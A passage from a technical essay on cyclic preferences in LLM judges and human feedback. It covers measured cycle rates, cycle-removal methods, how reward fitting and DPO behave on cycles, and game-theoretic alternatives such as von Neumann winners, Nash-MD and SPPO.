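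A single odd verdict can greatly raise this measure. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently from A down to G, except that it prefers G to A. All seven then belong to one group, so the measure is 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic. The measure can also reach 100% without any cycle of clear preferences. If a judge always prefers A to C, but its choices between A and B and between B and C depend on the order in which the responses are shown, all three responses count. A judge that cannot detect small differences would be expected to choose this way, and it may still have a sensible underlying ranking.

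In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to judge ten responses to each problem. They found at least one cycle for 64% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 38% of the mathematics problems in MATH. By the formula for ten responses, independent errors at rates of only about 3% and 1% would be enough to produce these results.

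Zhang and colleagues made the measurement closest to the training methods in later sections. They tested their Qwen3-14B judge on 100 prompts held out of training, using responses sampled from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they planned to fine-tune. With enough responses per prompt, cycles were frequent, and so were prompts without a Condorcet winner, whether the judge graded the whole checklist at once or each item separately. Both were less frequent when it graded the items separately.

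The comparison slightly favors the separate judge because Zhang and colleagues average its results over all pairs of a prompt and a checklist item. Its figure is therefore the chance of a cycle on one item, and a prompt with several items has several chances of a cycle. If each of five items had a 20% chance of a cycle, independently of the others, 67% of prompts would have a cycle on at least one item. A training method that keeps the items separate has to handle all of them, so the remaining cycles may affect a larger share of prompts than the average figure.

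### Random error or stable preference?

Repeating the comparisons removes cycles caused by random slips, but not cycles caused by a mistake the judge makes every time. A consistent mistake appears in the training data just as a considered preference would, so for training, whether a cycle persists when the comparisons are repeated matters more than whether it reflects a mistake.

Most of the rates for the better judges are low enough for random error to explain them, and errors are more common when the judge is less certain, as one would expect. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's main set of comparisons, swapping the order of two answers never changed JEV's choice when it gave that choice a probability above 95%, across about 12,000 pairs. When the probability was between 50% and 70%, swapping changed the choice 11% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo's extra cycles among similar models are also consistent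 with random error. But stable cycles are also most likely among close pairs, because a judge with several criteria has no obvious winner there, so both explanations predict this pattern.

A low rate of random slips doesn't rule out cycles either. When Denney and DiGiuseppe resent 493 requests to JEV unchanged, it chose the same winner 98.6% of the time, so many of its 639 cycles would probably reappear on a second run, whether they come from a rule or from a fixed bias. Xu and colleagues found more direct evidence in GPT-4-Turbo, which gave cyclic preferences on some instructions even though all three preferences stayed the same in both orders of presentation. Position bias cannot explain these cycles, and random slips are a poor explanation, though Xu and colleagues queried each order only twice.

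Gupta and Kumar call the violations "sparse noise" in one place and "not random noise" in another. They argue that the violations are noise because removing cycles did not bring the judges' rankings of the eight summarisation systems closer to human rankings. This is weak evidence, because removing a few cycles changes little, whatever caused them. Their worst case does look like guessing, however. On one article, 17 of Mistral's 56 triples were cyclic. Coin flips would give 14 on average, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20.

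In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges behave like a standard noise model, Bradley–Terry, as the number of items grows. They asked three small models which of two people more urgently needed housing or emergency care. If items are equally spaced on a Bradley–Terry scale and new items extend it, most triples eventually contain items that are far apart and easy to order, so the share of cyclic triples falls towards zero. For the three models, that share stayed about the same as items were added.

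We can learn little about the judges from that flat line, because Pokharel and colleagues made the smaller sets by drawing people at random from the full set and reusing the existing verdicts. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the full set, so the average cycle rate has to stay the same, even for a judge that fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Their comparison of repeated runs is more informative. Qwen2.5-7B gave the most stable rankings on all four datasets, yet had the most cycles on three of them. A judge can therefore contradict itself often and still produce much the same ranking each time. This could happen because its cycles are the same in every run, or because averaging over many comparisons steadies the ranking of a noisy judge.

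May's experiment suggests a better way to distinguish real cycles from random error. Researchers could choose responses for which a particular rule, such as counting wins across a checklist, predicts a cycle in a particular direction, then repeat each comparison many times. Random error would rarely produce a strong majority in the predicted direction for every comparison. The published rates can't make this distinction because they don't show which direction the cycles run or whether the same ones recur.

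### Removing cycles from the data

If cycles are mostly mistakes, it makes sense to remove them before training, as Yu and colleagues do with data used to train AI judges. Within each group of responses that contains a cycle, their filter ranks the responses by number of wins and discards the verdicts that disagree with the ranking. They applied it to verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max, kept about 80% of the data, and trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to imitate the remaining verdicts.

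On new responses, judges trained on the filtered data placed an average of 50.50% of responses in cyclic groups, compared with 64.28% for judges trained on all the data. Deleting a random 20% of the data brought no such improvement, so the gain came from which verdicts the filter removed. Agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. That is about four of roughly 650 test questions, which could easily be chance, although agreement rose for four of the five training sets and fell for none. The filter clearly made the judges more consistent, but consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since one that always preferred the longer response would have no cycles, apart from ties.

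Hu and colleagues remove cycles from the verdicts with a method called PGED. Several judges compare every pair of responses, and the method draws arrows from one response to another, weighted by how many times the first beat the second. It then removes arrows until no cycles remain, aiming to remove as little total weight as possible. Finding the exact minimum is too slow for large graphs, so PGED uses a fast approximation. It ranks each response by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows.

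Three small models picked the best of ten responses from Qwen2-72B on five benchmarks. Pooling their votes gave an average score of 54.9 with cycles left in and 57.0 with cycles removed. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024), the paper's first version, concludes from such gains that most observed cycles are noise. This is convincing for mathematics and programming, where a response is either right or wrong, so a cycle must involve a mistake. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, removing cycles raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 61.0 to 68.9, but the score on AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions rose only from 31.0 to 31.2. The weaker judges gained between 0.7 and 2.2 points on AlpacaEval, so some of their cycles on open-ended tasks were probably mistakes too.

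PGED provably recovers the true order with high probability given enough judges, but the proof assumes that a transitive order exists and that each judge reports it with independent errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to curate preference data for reward models, instead describes human preferences as often intransitive and treats the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation. Its pipeline still corrects or gives less weight to labels that create a cycle and contradict a reward model fitted to human-aligned data.

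Deleting cycles works best when one preference in the loop is much weaker than the others. If judges prefer A to B by nine votes to one, B to C by nine to one, and C to A by six to four, dropping the last preference leaves the order A, B, C and discards only a narrow majority. In the opening example, each response beats the next by two votes to one, so all three majorities are equally strong. PGED could rank A, B or C first, depending on how it breaks ties.

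## What reward-based fine-tuning does with a cycle

No reward function can match all the preferences in a cycle, because A beating B and B beating C require r(A) > r(B) > r(C), while C beating A requires r(C) > r(A).

This argument depends only on the order of the rewards, so replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another one does not help. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, so for any finite set of responses without ties, a reward that gives the winner of every pair the higher number exists exactly when the preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, there is always a Condorcet winner, so such a reward can be built by giving that response the highest number, the Condorcet winner among the remaining responses the next highest, and so on.

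When no reward fits the preferences, it isn't clear what training should aim for. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that there is then no optimal policy in the usual sense. The standard pipeline still fits a reward to such data and produces a policy, but that policy can depend on how the developers collected the comparisons.

### How sampling picks a winner

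The best Bradley–Terry fit has a simple property: for each response, the number of wins that the rewards predict equals the number of wins in the data. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives, for every response y,

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} n(y,y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) \;=\; \sum_{y' \neq y} n(y,y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

where n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons between y and y′. Take the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, and suppose the data cover the three pairs equally. Each response wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one rival and 1/3 with the other, or half overall. Equal rewards predict exactly that. Reinforcement learning then has no reward differences to work with, and the best policy is the reference policy.

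Sampling noise easily upsets this balance. With 100 comparisons per pair, it typically creates gaps of about 0.15 between the fitted rewards. At β = 0.1, a gap of that size makes one response four or five times as likely as another, if the reference policy produces them equally often.

More data would remove these chance gaps, but not the gaps that arise when some pairs appear more often than others. If the data contain ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the fitted rewards are about +0.29 for A, 0 for C and −0.29 for B. Training therefore favours A over C, although C beats A two times in three. The table compares the judge's preferences with the fitted model's predictions.

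| | Judge | Equal sampling | A–B ten times as often | A–C never compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 50% | 64% | 67% |
| B over C | 67% | 50% | 43% | 67% |
| C over A | 67% | 50% | 43% | 20% |

Oversampling A–B makes the model nearly right about that pair, but it then predicts the wrong winner for the other two pairs. If the data oversample B–C instead, B gets the highest reward, and if they oversample C–A, C does. Whoever decides how often to compare each pair can therefore give any of the three responses the highest reward.

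*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which the data contain no comparisons of A with C. The fitted reward then puts A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C, and the best policy without a penalty always produces A. This reward fits every recorded win rate perfectly, but it predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. Testing it on more comparisons of A with B and B with C would not reveal this error.

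### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe the general case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. If data is unlimited, all pairs are sampled equally and the reward model can give each response any number, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate against the others. This average is called the Borda count, after a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

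This follows from the equation above. With equal sampling, a response's total win rate must equal the sum of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over its rivals, and one response has a larger sum than another exactly when it has a larger reward. In the symmetric cycle, every response has an average win rate of one half, so all three rewards are equal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the result to any hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the objective the annotator had in mind, which varies when a developer pools comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. Groups of people and multiple objectives can both produce cycles, and the fit averages over the disagreement in either case.

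Averaging can contradict a majority even when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labelers rank three responses y₁, y₂, y₃ from best to worst, and three labelers rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Three out of five prefer y₃ to each of the others, so y₃ is the Condorcet winner. But y₁ beats y₂ unanimously, which gives it an average win rate of 70%, against 60% for y₃. Fitting Bradley–Terry to these preferences therefore gives y₁ a reward about 0.31 higher than y₃'s, although a reward that ranked the responses y₃, y₁, y₂ would agree with every majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with colours, in which a majority puts blue first but the reward favours red.

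This may be reasonable, since everyone ranks y₁ first or second, while two of the five rank y₃ last, and some people would call y₁ the better compromise. It is harder to defend letting the result depend on which other responses are in the set. Suppose the three-response cycle gains a fourth response, a paraphrase of B that fares exactly as B does against A and C and ties with B. A's average win rate rises to 56%, because there are now two responses it usually beats, while C's falls to 44% and both versions of B stay at 50%, so adding a copy of B makes A the winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to near-copies, which voting theorists call a clone effect, among the known weaknesses of Borda-like rules. Language models produce paraphrases all the time, so sampling every response equally often doesn't remove the problem.

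The average gives more weight to opponents that appear more often in the data. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example where a small change in sampling changes which response gets the highest reward. Half of their hypothetical users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response gets the highest reward when the third makes up 2% of the samples, but the first does when the third makes up 4%. The example involves no cycle and no shortage of data. Shirali and colleagues also found a reversal using rewards estimated from a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle, though they had to change the sampling considerably more.

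Real reward models do not meet the theorem's assumptions exactly. A neural network scores all responses with the same parameters, so it cannot set each score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that no rule limited to rewards that are linear in a response's features can reproduce the Borda ranking. The average win rate is therefore best read as the fit's target when the model is flexible and the data are plentiful.

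### From rewards to a policy

Reinforcement learning magnifies any reward gaps the fit produces, and a smaller β magnifies them more. For example, oversampling A–B gives rewards of +0.29 for A, 0 for C and −0.29 for B. If the reference policy produces all three responses equally often, the fine-tuned model at β = 1 produces A 43% of the time, C 32% and B 24%. At β = 0.1, the shares are 95%, 5% and 0.3%, and the model wins only 34% of comparisons with a policy that always produces C.

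A much smaller imbalance has the same effect if β is also smaller. If the data contain only 10% more comparisons of A with B than of any other pair, the model still produces A 88% of the time at β = 0.01.

As the penalty vanishes, a fully optimised policy settles on a single response, whether or not a Condorcet winner exists, unless responses tie exactly for the highest reward. Liu and colleagues call this collapse. If there is no Condorcet winner and no pair of responses ties, some other response beats the one the policy settles on. Even when the policy settles on a Condorcet winner, it stops producing the responses that a minority prefers. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, a fairer model would produce them in those proportions. That makes sense for matters of taste, but less for a question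 with one right answer.

Collecting preferences in rounds adds another problem, because the current model may rarely generate the response that would beat its usual one. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an online version of DPO in which the current model generates pairs of responses, a judge compares them, and the model trains on the results before generating more. Suppose a developer does this with β = 0.1, starts from the policy that produces A 95% of the time, and fits each new policy only to the latest round. About 90% of the pairs contain the same response twice. Nearly all the rest compare A with C, and C wins two thirds of those, so the next policy produces C 99.9% of the time. Training then stalls because B, the only response that beats C, now appears about three times in a million. Nan and colleagues warn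 that even when preferences fit a reward, this kind of training with a small β can take exponentially many rounds to find a good response that the reference policy rarely produces.

The developer could instead compare responses from the current policy with responses from the reference policy, so that all three keep appearing in the data. While the policy produces A, A beats B and loses to C, so C gets the highest reward. Once the policy has moved to C, B gets the highest reward, and after that A does again. Each policy usually beats the one before, yet after three rounds the model is back where it started. Keeping the data from earlier rounds slows this cycling, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

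DPO changes little of this. It minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss, with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of the reward. If the policy can take any form, sampling the cycle's pairs equally leaves it at the reference policy, and oversampling A–B gives A the same 95% share at β = 0.1. Shirali and colleagues prove that the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) ranks responses by average win rate, weighted by how often each opponent appears in the data. In practice, ordinary DPO differs from reinforcement learning because it trains only on recorded responses. Reinforcement learning also generates new ones, and what the policy learns from them depends on the reward model's predictions.

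### When the fitted reward gets it right

A cycle does less harm if it doesn't include the best response. In Liu and colleagues' table of four responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle and y₄ beats all three. With equal sampling, the fitted rewards for y₁ through y₄ are about −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06, so y₄ gets the highest reward. At β = 0.01 and with a uniform reference policy, the model produces y₄ 98% of the time. The rewards misorder two of the six pairs, y₁ against y₂ and y₂ against y₃, but the model rarely produces any of these three responses.

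Even this success depends on how often each response is sampled. The weak response y₁ loses to y₃ 54% of the time and to y₄ 53% of the time, so y₃ gets the highest reward if y₁ appears in the data more than five times as often as each of the others.

RLHF has worked well in practice despite these failures, and Xiao and colleagues try to explain why. They use two standard tests of voting rules. Condorcet consistency requires a rule to rank the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences form one. The example of the five labelers above shows that reward fitting does not satisfy either requirement in general.

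Xiao and colleagues then assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses, since paying two people for the same comparison would double the cost. Every win rate in the data is then 0 or 1, and the average win rate just counts how many rivals a response has beaten. A Condorcet winner has beaten all n − 1 of them and no other response can have beaten more than n − 2, so the winner gets the highest reward. By the same reasoning, if the labels form a ranking, the rewards reproduce it. (A response that never loses has no finite best-fitting reward, so the proof needs something to keep the numbers finite, such as the penalty on large rewards that Siththaranjan and colleagues add.)

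The theorem is correct about the recorded labels, but those labels can misrepresent the labelers' preferences. Suppose a different randomly chosen person from the five-labeler example judges each of the three pairs. The true Condorcet winner, y₃, wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. The compromise response, y₁, wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle, although the majority preferences do not. Conversely, if the true preferences form a cycle in which each response beats the next 2/3 of the time, a single label per pair will show no cycle two-thirds of the time, and the reward will then favor whichever response happened to win twice.

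Having one label per pair therefore explains how RLHF can be consistent with its data, but not why it would satisfy most users. Xiao and colleagues call this consistency largely a by-product of limited budgets. For data with several labels per pair, they propose fitting the reward to the majority vote on each pair. This ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule, and it picks y₃ in the five-labeler example. In the symmetric cycle, each response beats one other, so the rewards are equal again. The method also treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority.

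### Average utility

Reward fitting can rank the majority's choice highest even when users value the alternatives more on average. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of users who want a summary. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the long and short values reversed, and the third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so it is the Condorcet winner and also gets the highest fitted reward. Yet its average value is 1, compared with 1.33 for either alternative.

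*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how large such losses can get. In its model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger s means more decisive choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over possible populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility.

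Some loss is unavoidable. If each user supplies only one comparison, then with many possible responses no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

because comparisons understate strong preferences. Suppose users choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, which makes s about 4.6. Now let 18.7% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The comparisons between a and any other response come out even, although a has an average utility of 0.187 and the others 0.081. With one anonymous comparison per user, no method can tell which response is a. For this s the bound is 2.34.

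Nash learning from human feedback, a game-based method that the next section explains, achieves this bound exactly. Without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is above the bound but no higher than the bound's square, which is 5.5 in this example. When the policy must also stay close to the reference, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in s, and it has no limit if the developer can freely choose how often each pair appears. Gölz and colleagues prove the same for DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in their setting.

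The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the responses in the data and those the policy can produce. Suppose 96% of users value response c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 4% value b at 1 and the other two at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often (4.9% against 4.6%) because the 4% value it so highly. If 99% of the sampled responses are c, comparisons with c dominate the fit, and b gets a higher reward than a. If the reference policy also almost never produces c, the KL constraint effectively rules c out. RLHF then chooses b over a, although users prefer a 70% of the time and its average utility is five times as high. This failure occurs without a cycle, because the reward mainly reflects how a and b compare with c, even though the policy has to choose between a and b.

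These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate how often real data come close to them. Their exponential example also requires the compared responses to come from a distribution very different from the reference policy. Developers often use the same model for both, at least in the first round of training. How large RLHF's distortion can get in that case is an open question.

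## The von Neumann winner and self-play training for one objective

If no response beats all the others, a policy that always produces the same response usually has a rival that beats it. A policy that mixes responses can avoid this. In the even cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, a policy that produces each response a third of the time wins half of its comparisons with A, with B and with C, so no comparator can win a majority against it. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) calls a policy that wins at least half the time against every comparator a von Neumann winner. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues wanted a goal for systems that learn from pairwise choices, such as a search engine comparing two rankings of results, because a Condorcet winner often doesn't exist in these settings.

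The idea of a von Neumann winner is older than the name. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) credits earlier work on voting, including papers by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. Voting theorists call the von Neumann winner a maximal lottery, and Swamy and colleagues call it a minimax winner.

### Why one always exists

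Imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the win rate P(π ≻ π′), and the second player gets the remainder. A cautious first player looks for the policy with the best worst case, which guarantees

$$v = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This value v can't be above 1/2, because the second player could choose the same policy and tie. A von Neumann winner exists if v is 1/2.

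The proof combines two facts. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides may randomise. It implies that a player loses nothing by revealing a mixture first, so v is also equal to the minimum over π′ of the maximum over π. The other fact is symmetry: P(π ≻ π′) = 1 − P(π′ ≻ π). Together they give

$$v = \min_{\pi'}\,\max_{\pi}\, P(\pi \succ \pi') = 1 - \max_{\pi'}\,\min_{\pi}\, P(\pi' \succ \pi) = 1 - v$$

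so v = 1/2. When both players choose a von Neumann winner, neither can gain by switching, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

The argument requires that the players can randomise. If players in the even cycle each had to choose a single response, the first could guarantee no more than 1/3. The argument also requires the payoff to be a single number, so it fails when each comparison produces a list of numbers.

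If policies are unrestricted, a von Neumann winner wins at least half the time against any other policy on every prompt, because otherwise a competitor could exploit the prompts where the winner is weak. Dudík and colleagues also allow a restricted set of policies. In that case, the winner is a random choice among whole policies, and its guarantee holds only on average over prompts.

### An uneven cycle

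Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. The margins above one half are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Let a policy produce the three responses with probabilities a, b and c. The policy gains against A when it produces C and loses when it produces B, so it ties with A if 0.2c = 0.4b. It ties with B if 0.4a = 0.1c. So c is twice b and four times a, which makes a, b and c equal to 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

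| Opponent | Win rate of the mixture |
|---|---|
| Always A | 1/7 × 0.5 + 2/7 × 0.1 + 4/7 × 0.7 = 0.5 |
| Always B | 1/7 × 0.9 + 2/7 × 0.5 + 4/7 × 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Always C | 1/7 × 0.3 + 2/7 × 0.6 + 4/7 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

Any other opponent is a mixture of these three, so it ties as well. The same algebra shows that in every three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two.

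A has the highest average win rate against the other two (60%, against 55% for C and 35% for B), so a reward model fitted to equally sampled pairs would rank it first. But the von Neumann winner produces A least often, because A's share depends on the margin between B and C, which is the smallest of the three. Improving a response can also make the model produce it less often. If A improved until it beat B every time, its share would fall from 1/7 to 1/8.

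Near-copies of a response don't distort the von Neumann winner, though. Adding a paraphrase of B to the even cycle pushed A to the top of the fitted rewards, but in the von Neumann winner it only splits B's probability between the two versions. Dudík and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer the von Neumann winner to ranking by average win rate.

### When the winner is a lottery

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a von Neumann winner that always produces one response exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. That policy is then the only von Neumann winner. A policy that always produces y wins less than half the time against any response that beats y, so it can be a von Neumann winner only if y is the Condorcet winner. Conversely, any policy that sometimes produces another response loses to the policy that always produces the Condorcet winner.

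Without ties or a Condorcet winner, the mixture must contain at least three responses, because a mixture of two would lose to whichever of them beats the other. Liu and colleagues also show that a von Neumann winner only produces responses from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. Some members of the Smith set can also get no weight. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, y₃ beats y₄ and y₄ beats y₁. The only von Neumann winner splits its output equally among the first three and leaves out y₄, which loses to both y₂ and y₃ and beats only y₁.

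Liu and colleagues argue that this mixing preserves minority views. In Condorcet's example of three equal groups, each group's favourite makes up a third of the output. But minority views lose this protection whenever there is a Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the von Neumann winner always produces it, just as reward maximisation without a penalty does. Liu and colleagues reply that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows. However, their theorem concerns small panels of labelers, so the mixture would mostly reflect which few people labeled the data.

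Even in a true cycle, the von Neumann winner's shares don't follow the groups in an obvious way. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) imagine three groups that each have one firm opinion and are otherwise indifferent. The first prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃, and the third y₃ to y₂. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a fully optimised reward-based policy always produces y₁, while the von Neumann winner produces y₁ and y₂ 34% of the time each and y₃ 32% of the time. If the first group shrinks, y₃ loses share, even though that group has no opinion about y₃. Munos and colleagues consider the von Neumann winner's mix closer to the diversity of opinion. They also point out a real advantage, that the shares change smoothly with the size of the groups, whereas the reward-based policy can switch abruptly from one response to another.

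Each user also receives a single response drawn from the mixture, so in Condorcet's example everyone has a one-in-three chance of getting the response they rank last. Always producing A would give only one group its last choice, but that group would get it every time. Swamy and colleagues defend randomising because it leaves no large group consistently unhappy. This argument is persuasive for jokes or poems, less persuasive for medical questions, where two people with the same symptoms could get different advice by chance, and least persuasive when the cycle comes from a judge's mistakes.

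### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues turned the game into a training method for language models. They first train a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts P(y ≻ y′). Unlike a reward model, it can fit each pair separately. Including ten times as many comparisons of A with B in the data should not change its prediction for C against A, at least with plenty of data and a flexible network.

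They also add the usual penalty for straying from the reference policy, but charge it to both sides. The first player's payoff becomes

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Applying the penalty to both players keeps the game symmetric and makes the equilibrium unique, but the penalty also weakens the guarantee. In the uneven cycle, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces the three responses equally often, the equilibrium policy produces A about 28% of the time, B 20% and C 52%. This policy wins only 46% of comparisons with a policy that always produces C.

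Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps. It first blends the current policy with the reference policy to get an opponent,

$$\tilde{\pi}_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$$

where η is the step size. It then shifts probability toward the responses that do well against that opponent:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde{\pi}_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \tilde{\pi}_t)\big)$$

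Munos and colleagues prove that, if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, getting this bound below 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds, and halving β quadruples that number of rounds. The proof assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately, which is not possible with any neural network.

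For a language model, each training step samples one response from the current policy and another from the opponent, then compares them using the preference model. It raises the first response's probability if P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is positive and lowers it if negative. The developer chooses how much of the reference policy to blend into the opponent, from a weight of zero, where the model plays against itself, to a weight of one, where it plays against the fixed reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this choice as a trade-off: an equilibrium may be more robust because it doesn't depend on one dataset's responses, but staying near those responses may also help.

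In the 2023 experiments, models summarised Reddit posts and Google's PaLM 2 Large judged the summaries. The version with a blend weight of 0.125 won 60% of comparisons with a standard RLHF model and 59% with pure self-play, and it beat every other model in the comparison. Pure self-play won only 49% against RLHF. The model trained to beat the fixed reference won 15% against RLHF, and it beat even the reference less often than RLHF did (94% versus 99%). Such differences probably come more from tuning than from game theory. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all the game-based methods and say the experiments were not meant to show that any method is superior.

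### Why one model can play itself

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-player game can be solved by training one model against itself. If two copies of a model start out identical, the symmetry of the payoff gives both the same update, so they remain identical after every round and only one needs to be trained. Training two separate models against each other would take twice the memory, and such adversarial training is known to be unstable.

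The simplest version of the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

This is a "no-regret" rule, which means that over many rounds, with suitable step sizes, no fixed policy would have scored much better on average against the same opponents than the model did. The model played against its own policies, so its average score was exactly 1/2. No fixed policy therefore wins much more than half the time against the average of those policies, so that average is close to a von Neumann winner.

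The guarantee covers the average, not the final policy. In a three-way cycle, the single policies never get closer to the von Neumann winner π* at all, because

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\!\big[e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}\big] - \eta\,P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t)$$

The last term is η/2, since π* ties with everything. The term before it is at least η/2, because the win rates in the exponent average 1/2 and the exponential function curves upward. With η = 1 and equal starting shares in the uneven cycle, the first update raises A's share to 36%, although its share in the von Neumann winner is 14%. The divergence rises from 0.143 to 0.145. Once A is common, later updates favour C, then B, and the policy circles the target. Nash-MD's pull toward the reference policy lets its final policy settle.

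Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm is easy to add to existing reinforcement learning code. It keeps a queue of recent attempts, typically 10 to 100, and rewards each new attempt by its win rate against the queue. They tested it on small choice problems and simulated control tasks, not on language models. When three groups, each with a consistent ranking, together produced a cycle over three options, the algorithm found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while a policy trained with a continually updated reward model usually settled on a single option. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on cyclic preferences over where on a plane it finished, and over the course of training it swept out full circles, as the theory predicts. But when they flipped some of the judge's verdicts at random, the reward model did noticeably better than the algorithm in some environments, presumably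 because fitting it averages out the noise.

### Self-play at scale

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adapted the same update to large language models. Their method, SPPO, has four steps in each round:

1. The current model writes five responses to each prompt.
2. A preference model compares every pair. A response's average win rate against the five serves as an estimate of its win rate against the current model.
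3. The method keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for each prompt.
4. Training moves the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one toward η × (win rate − 1/2).

A response that wins half the time should keep its probability, and one that wins more often should become more likely. But DPO only widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so both can become less likely.

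Wu and colleagues prove that the average policy approaches a von Neumann winner at a rate of 1/√T if η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Their experiments were far from these conditions, since they ran only three rounds, set η to 1,000 and evaluated each round's policy instead of the average. With η = 1,000, the update formula says a response that wins 60% of the time should become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, so the short training runs presumably limit the change much more than the formula does.

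SPPO's results were strong for 2024, though the models tested are now several generations old. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4-Turbo, three rounds of SPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate from 17.1% to 28.5%. Three rounds of DPO with the same prompts and preference model raised it to 22.3%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%. The comparison with DPO doesn't show that handling cycles caused the gain, because Wu and colleagues didn't measure how often their preference model produced cycles, and SPPO also differs from DPO in how it treats each response's probability.

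### Preference models that can hold a cycle

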